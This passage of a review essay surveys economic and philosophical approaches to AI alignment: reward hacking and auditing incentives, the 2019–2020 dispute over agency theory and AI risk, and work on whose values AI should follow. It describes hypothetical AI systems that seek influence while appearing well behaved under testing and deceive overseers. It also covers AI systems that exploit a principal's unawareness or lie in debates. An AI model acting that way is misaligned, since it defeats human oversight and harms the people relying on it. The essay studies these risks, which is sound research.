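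The simulations supported this. After a shock to members' confidence, when signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and silly rules governed 90 percent of encounters, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members each on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was the better outcome because membership was no longer worthwhile. In groups whose members were already confident, silly rules only reduced payoffs.

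Here Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrowed a working model from legal theory. But the simulated members stand in for people, and no AI system had to learn from them, so the advice for AI is an inference from the results. They advise that a system should expect dress codes to vary between places more than speed limits do, and that if it can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. They also asked whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would make it harder for human drivers to judge whether the important rules still held, but left the question open.

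In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) tested silly rules on programs that learned everything by trial and error. Eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began getting only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard to work out which berry had caused the drop.

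Agents could also zap each other, and normally the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a way that only the others could see, and an attacker gained 15 points for zapping a marked agent instead of losing 20. The third kept this taboo and added the same one for a harmless berry.

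The group did better with the poison taboo than without it, and better still with the pointless taboo added. The pointless taboo gave agents more violations to punish, so they learned enforcement faster. Learning to avoid one berry applies only to that berry, but the skill of spotting and punishing a marked agent works for every taboo. Once enforcement was reliable, it taught the other agents what to avoid. Silly rules therefore helped here by giving agents practice, whereas in the earlier simulations they helped by giving information. The experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing violations, so the result doesn't explain where taboos or the incentive to enforce them come from.

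Other researchers have separated learning a rule from having a reason to obey it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents learned a group's norms by watching experienced members and passed them on to newcomers without any punishment. The experiments left open why an agent would comply. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on silly rules. A model has to infer 48 invented norms, such as writing more than 400 words, from how a community behaves. Since the norms are new and arbitrary, a model that follows them must have learned them during the experiment.

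### Turning the comparison around

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, accepted the 2018 table of parallels but used it in the opposite direction, to draw lessons for economic policy from machine learning. They argue that a company that maximises profit under explicit laws tends to end up at the edge of what is legal, where a small flaw in the law can do real damage. They prove this only for linear problems but point to corporate lobbying as a sign that it holds more widely. They also observe that deep learning succeeded at tasks such as translation where hand-written rules had failed, and that the number of rules needed to write out a neural network grows exponentially with its number of layers. They conclude that broad principles, interpreted by people, should govern companies better than detailed rules. For example, a tax code might require a company to pay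 a fair share instead of listing every deduction.

LaCroix and Bengio concede that they haven't listed any differences between companies and learning systems. One important difference seems to be that a translation network learns its unwritten standard from millions of examples, while a company learns what "fair share" means from a handful of rulings and can hire lawyers to try to persuade the judge. LaCroix and Bengio's case for principles over rules may still be right, but it needs evidence from regulation.

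### Language models and an unfinished programme

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) revisited incomplete contracts for language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. Gillian Hadfield is one of the 17 authors. They define a contract as a pair $(a, r)$, where $a$ is the model's action and $r$ is the reward function. Seven years after the original paper, they write that the implications of incomplete contracting for language models "remain underexplored".

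Their own paper changes little. It leaves out technical details by design, and many of its suggestions, such as training a model on written principles or having models debate each other, already existed under other names. The formal part also strains the comparison. It treats a user's prompt as an offer that the model can accept or reject, and defines rejection as failing to converge on the desired output, but that is a failure of training, which is different from refusing an offer.

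One reason the idea has stayed underexplored may be that developers who can simply retrain a model have little use for economics about parties who can walk away or demand payment. AI researchers also had their own name, reward hacking, for the part of the economics that applies most directly. The implied terms from the legal half of the comparison are more useful to them, but somebody has to decide whose norms supply those terms. Stanczak and colleagues, who take a similar view, warn against treating alignment as a contract that designers should complete, and want the public to help decide what models optimise for.

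Some recent papers solve an economic model of alignment, including *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which builds on multi-tasking. Fewer papers report experiments that use such a model to train a system. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, but they started from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

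Their model has a solver, which answers questions and gains $\Omega$ from a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to check. The solver receives $r_A$ if its answer is good or nobody checks it, and $r_M$ if the auditor catches a bad one. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for a catch, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each check and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

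$$p_{\text{good}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

The penalty $r_M$ doesn't appear in the formula for how often the solver gives good answers. Suppose that $\Omega$ is 0.5, the gap between $r_A$ and $r_M$ is 2, and the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for a check and loses 0.5 for a false alarm. The solver then gives good answers 60 percent of the time, and the auditor checks 25 percent of all answers. Doubling the gap leaves good answers at 60 percent because the auditor reduces its checking to 12.5 percent. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 4 increases good answers to 87 percent.

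Agarwal and colleagues borrow an actual model, and its recommendations aren't obvious. They also avoid the question of whether an AI model wants anything by treating an incentive as just a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely. But the borrowed model's equilibrium isn't stable, so they didn't train towards it. Instead, a separate program kept adjusting both sides' rewards while the solver and auditor learned. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on programming problems, this cut hallucinations by 52 percent compared with their best baselines. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, it cut them by 32 percent compared with a fixed reward.

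The experiment is better evidence for adjusting rewards during training than for Becker's theory. It also barely addresses incomplete contracts. Programming suits a theory of enforcement because tests can usually show whether code works. An incomplete contract leaves something out, like the reward function in the 2018 paper, which didn't cover the vase that the robot broke.

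## The dispute over agency theory and AI risk, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used economics to argue for worrying less about AI risk, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had looked to it for help with alignment. He drew on agency theory, the branch of economics that studies principals, agents and problems such as moral hazard. He cited the field's general record rather than a particular model or theorem, observing that a field with 234,000 papers on Google Scholar contained nothing like the disaster an AI researcher had just described. The strength of this evidence depends on what agency theorists had looked for.

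### Two ways of losing control

In March 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. He thought AI was unlikely to fail in the stereotyped way, with a malicious system that suddenly overpowers everyone. He described two other failures.

One of Christiano's worries was that machine learning would make society much better at pursuing goals it can measure, and that other goals would lose out. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count the people it persuades, but it can't learn that way how to help Bob work out whether he should. Police forces judged on complaints and on the public's sense of security would end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. People would fix the worst measures for a while, until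 the system became too complicated for them to follow. They would also be getting richer for a while, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

The other failure is more sudden. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. Tests of good behaviour may not eliminate it, since looking well behaved also helps it gain influence. Such systems would be useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock, when many of them might fail at once and people could not recover. Christiano didn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

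He compared the early stages to corporate lobbying and to principal-agent problems in human institutions.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson replied on his blog that spring with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He distinguished two problems with relying on an agent. Because nobody else can see everything the agent knows and does, it may earn an agency rent, which is what it gains above the least it would accept. The principal may also get less of what she wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

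Hanson expected both costs to grow roughly in line with the activity. If AI lets people do twice as much, he reasoned, they lose about twice as much to agency problems and are still better off. He argued that Christiano could be right only if the losses outgrew the gains until people were worse off than before, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support that.

Economists have found many things that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily. According to Hanson, they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, whom he considered infinitely smart, and these agents still earn only modest rents. He suspected that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help managing a kingdom would do better with more capable advisers.

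Hanson also thought that even if he was wrong about the problem's size, it was too early to put much effort into it. He repeated this that September in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), arguing that people will know more later and that resources spent on the problem now could be used for other things.

### How an agent earns a rent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is worth 2,000 to the principal if it succeeds and 500 if it fails. If the agent coasts, the project succeeds one time in three. If he works hard, which costs him 30, it succeeds two times in three. The principal sees the result but not the effort. She can pay him a bonus for success but can't fine him for failure. Economists call this assumption limited liability, and *Bayesian Agency* (2021) describes it as common in contract theory.

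The agent works hard only if a bonus of $b$ makes it worth his while:

$$\frac{2}{3}b - 30 \ge \frac{1}{3}b, \qquad \text{so } b \ge 90.$$

| Average per project | No bonus | Bonus of 90 | Effort visible, pay of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Payment to the agent | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Principal's gain | 1,000 | 1,440 | 1,470 |
| Agent's gain after effort | 0 | 30 | 0 |

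The agent would have done the work for 30 but receives 60 on average, so his agency rent is 30. Charging him 30 up front to take the job would remove this rent and raise the principal's gain to 1,470. But he would need to have the money and be willing to lose it if the project failed, like the taxi driver who buys his cab.

As with the insurer and the careless driver, a conflict of interest alone doesn't cause the problem. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) quotes the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who point out that a contract could control the agent perfectly if he had no private information. The rent also grows when results are a weaker sign of effort. If hard work raised the chance of success only from a third to a half, the bonus would have to be 180 and the rent would be 60.

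Hanson's scaling argument holds in this example. Multiplying every amount by ten, including the cost of effort, raises both the principal's gain and the agent's rent tenfold. But the model's assumptions rule out a disastrous delegation. The principal understands the situation perfectly and can always choose to pay nothing and keep her 1,000, so she can't lose from offering the bonus.

Rents and failures also don't always occur together. If success were worth only 650, hard work would add 50 to the project's value and cost the agent 30, for a net gain of 20. But the principal would have to pay 60 on average to get the agent to work hard, so she wouldn't offer the bonus. The agent would earn no rent, and the gain would be lost.

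### Armstrong's deposed monarchs

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson in May 2019 with *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, which takes up the example of the child ruler. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal. The model in the worked example, for instance, doesn't allow the agent to take the 2,000 and leave. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems, and Armstrong thought nobody could count on that.

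In the discussion, a commenter objected that a list of deposed children is a selected sample. If advisers depose children no more often than adults, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not increase the risk of being deposed. This is a fair criticism of using the monarchs as evidence about intelligence. It is less of a problem for Armstrong's point about institutions, because he only needs to show that agents sometimes take everything when nobody can stop them.

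Christiano answered the child-ruler example differently, arguing that the child may suffer when a neighboring king gets smarter advisers, because competition then forces the child to hand over more and more decisions without being able to follow them. Hanson's comparison leaves out this competition, since it involves one principal choosing from a better pool of agents.

### Carlier and Davidson's review

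In February 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, after consulting Christiano, Hanson and several economists. They first asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, giving people a new competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would still have a smaller share of influence over the future, and a conflict could leave them worse off in absolute terms.

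Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency theory doesn't describe the main loss. For example, an economist can calculate how much an employee earns by shirking. But if the employee uses the money to buy a gun and shoots her employer, the harm isn't an agency rent, and no model of shirking would have predicted it. The literature is therefore consistent with Christiano's scenario but provides little evidence for it.

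This removes much of the conflict with Hanson but narrows the original claim. Christiano's essay described companies that begin by delivering value to consumers and later turn to manipulation, extortion and theft. That sounds like agency failure in Hanson's sense, and Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson's reading was reasonable without the later clarification.

They still think the size of ordinary rents matters, because AI systems that earn none would struggle to accumulate influence. More complex tasks and poorer monitoring would raise rents. Competition would lower them, and copying an AI system is much easier than training another human worker. But Hanson lists easy coordination between agents as an aggravating factor, and copies of one system might coordinate well, so the net effect of copying isn't obvious.

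### Why the models cannot rule out accidents

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than anything else and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never intended. In terms of agency theory, the principal is unaware of an action the agent can take.

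Adding one option to the worked example shows this. Suppose the agent can make the project register as a success every time, at a cost of 5 to himself and a loss of 10,000 to the principal. A principal who knows about this option and can't block it pays no bonus and keeps her 1,000, but one who has never thought of it offers 90. The agent then nets 85 by causing the disaster, compared with 30 for honest work.

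Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson point out that this assumption rules out this kind of accident, so the modest rents in these models are no evidence against it. Their further claim that the accident scenario involves very high agency rents seems wrong on the usual definition. In the extended example, the principal loses over 10,000 while the agent's rent is only 85, so small rents do not imply small losses.

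They also expected little from models with an unaware principal. They described to the economist Daniel Garrett an AI system that cuts carbon dioxide through a chemical reaction that also kills everyone. Garrett replied that it is easy to write a model in which the principal rewards this by mistake. The conclusion follows so directly from the assumption that economists may have seen little point in studying such models. The real uncertainty is whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model that assumes they do can't resolve it. Modellers would also have to guess what actions a superintelligent system could take.

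### Two papers, and some further difficulties

Most risk scenarios involve an AI system more intelligent than the people it works for. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, by their own account, and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that this reflects the questions economists ask. Economists often study a capable company that exploits its customers' mistakes, and in those models the company is the principal.

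Hanson claimed that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more problematic, but this means little if almost nobody has varied the gap in intelligence. He maintained in discussion that models of limited principals with perfectly rational agents do exist and don't show huge extra rents. When a commenter asked for references, he linked three papers, but the commenter found that they limited either the agent's rationality or both parties' equally.

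Agency models are also brittle, meaning that small changes in their assumptions can change their conclusions. Carlier and Davidson quote an admission in the textbook *Contract Theory* that economists have very few general results about the best form of contract. They therefore doubt that anyone can give a single answer about how large AI agency rents will be.

Carlier and Davidson give less weight than Armstrong does to the problem of enforcing contracts with AI systems. They suggest that courts and police might cope with systems of roughly human intelligence, or use powerful AI to enforce contracts. If the contracts turned out to be unenforceable, they argue, people would notice and stop using them. A commenter replied that this assumes people get a chance to learn from failure, and that they might also carry on because the benefits outweigh the losses they have seen so far. The reply is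 convincing, because a system that behaves well until it can escape punishment gives nobody a reason to stop using it beforehand.

The smallest difficulty, in their view, is that AI systems don't work for wages. They suggest replacing wages with something else the system cares about, such as computing power for its own purposes. This substitution matters more than they allow, because if the payment is just the reward used in training, designers can set it as far below zero as they like and the program can't quit. Limited liability then no longer holds, and the rent in the worked example disappears. A rent that could make an AI system powerful must be something it can keep and use. As Carlier and Davidson note, some systems are switched off after each task, so it would be hard for them to save anything.

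### The replies

Hanson denied the review's claim that he saw the literature as strong evidence against high rents. He said he had only placed the burden of argument on people who think the AI case is radically different from the cases economists have studied. This accurately describes his closing argument, but his post had also used the modest rents in existing models to make Christiano's fear look unlikely.

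He dismissed the complaints that the models were brittle and limited, saying critics could make them about any theory. He also pointed out that real principals are often unaware of things, so if models without unawareness missed a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to build better ones. When Carlier and Davidson repeated that such models teach little, he answered that supply and demand is also simple but still useful. They agreed that the accident scenario requires unawareness on a far larger scale than ordinary life does, and that this counts somewhat against it.

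Carlier and Davidson had originally claimed in their review that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring guarantee agents some rent. The forum contributor Wei Dai asked why agents wouldn't compete this rent away by offering to work for less, and cited a model from a lecture in which the agent's effort is hidden but the agent earns no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could" in their claim. They replied that only something close to perfect competition would eliminate rents, but this didn't fully satisfy him.

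The answer is clearer under limited liability. Suppose a rival in the worked example offers to do the job for a bonus of 80. He would net about 23 by working hard and 27 by coasting, so he would coast. The principal can work this out and would reject his offer, however many agents want the job. Competition removes the rent only if agents can pay for the job in advance, in which case they would bid up to 30.

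A curator at LessWrong praised the review but complained that it didn't explain how its authors had searched. This is a serious weakness in a literature review, because several of the conclusions rest on a failure to find papers, and a reader couldn't repeat the search or spot what it had missed. However, Hanson's failure to produce a counterexample gives the finding some support.

On balance, the exchange weakened the agency literature as evidence against catastrophe, because most of the models exclude the conditions that worry people. It gave no reason to expect a catastrophe either. Hanson reasonably asked for a concrete model in which a wide gap in intelligence creates large losses, and the review didn't supply one.

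### Models with weaker principals since 2020

Economists have since built more models in which the agent is aware of more than the principal. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a buyer who doesn't know how low or how high a supplier's costs might be. Before the buyer offers a set of contracts, the supplier can tell her about possibilities she has missed.

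If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her. For example, a homeowner may believe that a job costs any builder at least 8,000 dollars, when a new method costs 5,000. A builder who uses the new method keeps quiet and pockets the difference, and one who doesn't use it doesn't want to look expensive. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, the high-cost suppliers all speak up, because otherwise she would offer them nothing they could accept. With three possible cost levels, the two cheaper types of supplier also want her to know, since they look better next to a more expensive possibility. With more than three levels, this is not always true.

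These results are less obvious than Garrett's remark suggests. Francetich and Schipper also describe a 2021 model by Lei and Zhao in which principals who have overlooked more contingencies delegate a large set of projects. But a principal who is unaware of something isn't necessarily less intelligent. The buyer in Francetich and Schipper's model reasons carefully about why a supplier chose to speak, and she stands to lose only money on a purchase.

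Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, and asks when delegation makes sense if the agent's values and abilities are both uncertain. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) calculates rents in AI delegation, which Carlier and Davidson had found nobody doing, but the agent that earns them is the company providing the model.

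Sornwanee (2026), *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, comes closest to the kind of paper the review was meant to find. In the paper's model, a person asks superintelligent agents that know the truth a question with two possible answers. The agents reason perfectly, but the questioner treats each piece of evidence as if nobody had selected it to persuade her. Each agent mainly wants the questioner to choose its answer, and slightly prefers that she be wrong. The true answer is slightly easier to support.

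The agents commit to their answers in turn and then argue if they disagree. If they all agree, the principal has to accept their answer, so a single agent lies. With two agents, the second could beat a lie by telling the truth, because truth wins an evenly matched debate, so both tell the truth. With three, the majority wins and truth's small advantage no longer matters, so all three lie. Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues, with agents telling the truth when their number is even and lying when it is odd. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the principal to be right. This is the kind of brittleness Carlier and Davidson described, and it would be unwise to use the theorem to choose the number of agents in a real debate.

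## Moral and political philosophy on whose values to follow, 2018 to 2026

Agency theory takes the principal's wishes as given. Economists can use it to study how a homeowner gets a builder to build the extension she wants, but it doesn't address whether she ought to want it, or what the builder owes a neighbour whose sunlight it will block. Moral and political philosophers study such questions, and from about 2018 several papers applied their work to AI alignment.

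*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits alignment into two problems. The technical problem is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative problem is which values to encode and who has the right to choose them.

Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that the technical problem can be solved first and the values loaded later, because the training method may favour some moral theories over others. A reinforcement learning agent maximises a total, much as act utilitarianism tells people to produce the greatest total happiness. Rights don't fit this pattern so easily. If a hundred researchers would each gain a little from reading one patient's medical records, her right to privacy forbids them to read the records, however large the total gain.

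The argument shows that some values are harder to encode than others, but not that any are impossible to encode. A designer can write a reward function that penalises reading private records, although a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh the penalty. Part of the argument is also out of date. Gabriel pointed out that some moral theories require a system to understand reasons, which most systems in 2020 couldn't do. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, though it's less clear how far those reasons guide what they do.

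Designers also cannot avoid the normative problem by having a system learn values from people's behaviour. They still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and that behaviour may be wrong. A system that learned from a company that never promoted women would learn not to promote them.

### Six answers to one request

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. To see how they differ, suppose Sam tells an AI assistant, "Book me the cheapest flight to Las Vegas on Friday." Sam gambles heavily, is behind on his rent and wrongly believes he has a system for beating roulette. He has also promised to help his mother move house on Saturday.

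| Target | What the assistant does | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Books the cheapest ticket, which lands on Sunday after two long stops | Too literal |
| Expressed intentions | Books the cheapest ticket that gets Sam there on Friday night | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Books that flight and moves Sam's savings into his gambling account, as he has done before every trip | People often choose things that are bad for them |
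| Informed preferences | Books the flight but leaves the savings alone, because Sam would bet less if he understood roulette | Well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interests | Books nothing and pays the rent | What benefits one person can wrong another |
| Values | Delays the booking until Sam has found someone else to help his mother | People disagree about values |

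Revealed preferences appeal to engineers because a system can observe behaviour, but many goals can explain the same behaviour. For example, Sam's past trips don't show whether he loves gambling or can't stop. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people adapt to deprivation. Someone who has always been poor may ask for little, and a system that gave her only that would preserve the unfairness.

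Gabriel prefers values because they can include the other five targets. Values therefore work more as rules for when to follow those targets than as a sixth target. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed it might let Sam gamble away his own money but not his mother's.

Gabriel also defines values loosely, as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, while allowing that such facts may not exist. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this definition is hard to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people which criteria mattered in choices they have made.

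### Fair principles without moral agreement

Gabriel argues that even a proof of the true moral theory wouldn't solve the normative problem, because reasonable people would still disagree with the theory. Building AI around it would impose one group's morality on everyone else. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, and takes three candidates from political theory.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. The philosopher John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus". A Christian may support human rights because life is sacred, and an atheist because rights reduce suffering. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they give an AI system little guidance on choosing among the actions they permit. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which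 found convergence on principles such as fairness and transparency but substantial disagreement about what they meant.

Another candidate is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI to be safe, and probably to want some human control over it. He is less sure that they would insist on AI helping the worst-off first.

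The last candidate is to combine people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or through voting and debate. Adding up preferences runs into the paradoxes of social choice theory, including Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Voting and debate have an advantage over the veil because real people have endorsed the result, as with legislation.

Gabriel borrows procedures rather than results, and Rawls designed his procedures for the basic institutions of a society. People can't easily leave a state, but they can often stop using an app. Philosophers disagree about whether Rawls's principles apply to private companies. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some apply them only to institutions with legal power to coerce. Rawls's procedures therefore seem to suit an AI system that decides welfare claims better than one that recommends films.

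### Four principles that cannot all hold

A fair procedure could still select principles that contradict each other. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, drew attention to such contradictions in population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist. He took them from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In the simplest, four principles look reasonable:

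1. Making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living doesn't make the world worse.
2. If a small group is very well off and a large enough group is badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level slightly above the badly-off group's.
3. Between two populations of the same size, an equal one in which everyone is better off than anyone in the other is better.
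4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Now compare four worlds, with made-up welfare scores. A score just above zero means a life barely worth living.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | The same 10 people at 101, and 990 more at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
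| C | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| D | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

By principle 1, B is at least as good as A. By principle 2, C is at least as good as B. (Anyone who thinks 990 people aren't enough for this step can add more.) By principle 3, D is better than C. But by principle 4, A is at least as good as D. These comparisons form a circle, so no ranking of the four worlds satisfies every principle. A system that maximises total welfare picks D and breaks principle 4. One that maximises average welfare ranks A above B and breaks principle 1.

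Eckersley proposes that the system should be uncertain instead, for example by leaving some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two pairs unranked. If it declines to compare A with B but accepts the other three steps, then A is at least as good as D, D is better than C, and C is at least as good as B. It follows that A is better than B, so the pair is ranked after all.

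The other way is to give each possible ranking a probability. Eckersley proves that with a cycle of $n$ steps, at least one principle must have at least a $1/n$ chance of being wrong. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the principles' chances of being wrong add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one of them must be 25 percent or higher.

### From the theorem to the design of AI

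Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome. He uses one previously proven result and adds two of his own, but they don't support this recommendation without further premises.

The contradiction appears only when all four worlds are possible, because a system can rank any three of them without breaking a principle. Few systems choose between ten happy people and a thousand barely happy ones. Eckersley replies that a system that allocates medical resources already affects how long people live and how many children they have, and that a chain of small decisions can add up. This reply works fairly well for health policy but is weaker for his example of software that assesses criminal defendants, where the number of people who will exist is rarely the issue.

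A designer could also keep the complete ranking and give up a principle. Some philosophers, for example, accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much. This is a sensible political judgement, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

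Uncertainty doesn't remove the need to act, either. Suppose a system gives equal probability to four rankings of worlds A, B, C and D, each of which breaks a different principle. It then gives a 75 percent probability that B beats A, that C beats B, that D beats C and that A beats D. If it meets these choices one pair at a time and always takes the likelier improvement, it cycles, as majority preferences can in Condorcet's paradox. Eckersley suggests that a system should ask for supervision unless one option is clearly the most likely to be best. With all four worlds available, each is equally likely to be best, so the system would ask a person, who faces the same contradiction.

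He ends by conjecturing that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain of their goals won't, unless those others threaten a wide range of goals. The second conjecture seems doubtful, because money and computing power are useful for most goals, so an agent that doesn't know which goal is right still has a reason to collect them.

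### Testing the veil of ignorance

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested one of Gabriel's procedures on real people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the responses of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies the participants believed they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control condition knew their own field before choosing, while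 the rest chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live game with moving figures | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
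| 5 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 196 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6. If half the control group made that choice, about 72 percent of people behind the veil would. The first study's estimate is very imprecise, so the two large studies are a better guide.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave people a new field and asked them to choose again for a further, hypothetical round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66 percent in the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 percent in the control group. The veil didn't have this effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest. When that choice no longer suited them, 29 percent in the veil group kept it, compared with 33 percent in the control group.

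Weidinger and colleagues attribute the results to thoughts of fairness. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 percent. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness. Studies 4 and 5 also raise doubts, because people favoured the worst-off even when the worst-off were programs, and the effect was no longer significant once the word "disadvantaged" was removed. The researchers infer that people need words to reason morally, but people may also have used the word as a clue to which answer sounded kind.

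The economist John Harsanyi expected people behind a veil of ignorance to choose the highest average return, since each has an equal chance of being anyone, while Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off. Most people behind the veil in the experiment did what Rawls expected, but they had only two principles to choose from and a bonus of at most £1.50 at stake. In earlier experiments with more options, people often preferred a guaranteed minimum combined with a high average.

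Rawls's main argument is that principles are fair if people would choose them under conditions where nobody can favour themselves. This isn't a prediction, so if everyone in the study had chosen the largest harvest, a follower of Rawls could reply that they had reasoned badly or that the conditions were wrong. The study's conditions were much weaker than his. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, Rawls's veil hides people's race, gender, education and even psychological dispositions, whereas the study's veil hid only each participant's field of trees. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that data can't settle what is fair. They do have decent evidence that a veil makes people choose less selfishly and stand by the choice, which matters to anyone who wants to use one in practice.

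### The case for and against preferences

Much alignment research still tries to align AI with people's preferences. RLHF, for example, does this by fitting a score to people's choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this approach, which they call "preferentist". They dispute that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents must do so, and that AI should serve one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

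The best defence of combining preferences is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent gives each outcome a number and picks the option with the highest average. Suppose that everyone obeys this theory and shares the same beliefs about the facts, and that an AI system obeys it too. Suppose also that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

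$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

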